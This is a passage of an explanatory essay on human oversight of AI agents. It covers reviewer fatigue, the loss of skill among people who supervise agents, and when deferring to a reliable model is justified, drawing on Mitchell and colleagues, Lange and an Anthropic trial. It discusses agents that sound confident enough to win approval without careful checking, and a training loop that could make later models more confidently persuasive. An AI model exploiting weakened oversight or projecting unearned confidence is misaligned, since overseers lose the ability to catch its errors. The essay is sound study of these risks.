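These figures depend on Turan's assumption about how reviewers tire, not on measurements of real reviewers, and Turan presents a study of people as the next step. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is too generous. The guard scores the risk of actions rather than its own judgment, but an agent that underrates itself creates the same problem for the reviewer. The models that escalated most of their cases in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment would quickly use up a reviewer's attention, whether they escalated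 because of low confidence or a high threshold.

### Can oversight wear down the overseer?

Giving reviewers fewer cases may solve the problem of fatigue but leave them out of practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that long use of agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They apply an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and know what is happening, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

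An agent's user has to pursue a goal while also judging each action the agent proposes, following its plan and anticipating harm. Because the agent works faster than the user can read, the user starts to rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. After approving many harmless requests, people stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback, so if tired users approve work because it sounds confident, the next model could sound even more confident.

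Better calibration would not remove this danger. A well-calibrated agent would escalate only the hard cases, so its overseer would get no practice on ordinary ones and would have to handle each hard case with little knowledge of what came before. An agent that asked about everything would give the overseer more practice but would also encourage them to approve requests without checking them.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want agents to interrupt people at moments that call for careful thought, and to help them see the work as a whole again. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them time to keep up their professional skills. For example, a hospital could have its doctors diagnose a sample of cases before they see the model's answers. This would also show how often the doctors and the model are each right.

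The argument is plausible, but it appears in a position paper with no new experiment. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, studies of other AI tools, and users' own accounts. That evidence is good reason to expect some loss of skill, but it can't show how fast people who oversee current agents lose the ability to catch mistakes, or whether the proposed measures prevent that loss. Measuring this would require testing the same reviewers on planted errors over several months, alongside a similar group who still do the work themselves.

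### When following the model is right

People who follow a model aren't necessarily careless. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the track-record argument, which philosophers first made about human experts. On this argument, if an adviser is more reliable than you, you will be right most often if you adopt its answers, and mixing in your own opinion can only lower your accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34% of cases, and the model is right in 79% of those. A doctor who always follows the model is right 90% of the time, one who follows it in a random half of the disagreements is right 80% of the time, and one who never follows it is right 70% of the time.

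Lange accepts that some AI systems deserve this kind of authority but rejects the conclusion that their answers should replace a person's own reasons. A system may not have considered something the person knows. Users may also come to see a system with a good record as infallible, especially since it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. And if the system gives no reasons, a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with its answer will not understand the case.

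Lange instead defends a total-evidence account, in which the model's answer is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. A person should normally follow a reliable system but hold back if

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same error
- an equally reliable person or system disagrees
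- the person has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider.

In the example, the doctor's general disagreement isn't a good enough reason to overrule the model. But if the patient has just mentioned a medicine that isn't in the records, the model's 90% no longer applies, because it comes from cases where the model had the important facts.

Well-calibrated confidence would help people apply Lange's list, though a model's stated confidence isn't on it. If a model is right 90% of the time overall but reports 55% confidence in a particular diagnosis, the doctor has a reason to look further. An overconfident model doesn't provide that warning, so a person who relies on it because of its good record may do so in exactly the cases where that record doesn't reflect how accurate it is.

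Anthropic's trial hints at how much people could lose by ignoring a capable agent. Besides the 50 analysts in the trial, 11 chose to work without AI. According to IT之家, 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. The comparison is weak because the group was small and its members chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort.

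If the difference is real, the analysts had good reason to trust the agent's code, but that didn't justify letting the agent decide whether the cooperative should care more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. The agent had no track record on that question because the question had no right answer. On Lange's account, the analysts should follow the agent on the code and form their own view on the cooperative's priorities. But it takes attention and professional skill to tell the two kinds of question apart while the agent argues fluently for one option, and Mitchell and colleagues expect overseers to lose both.
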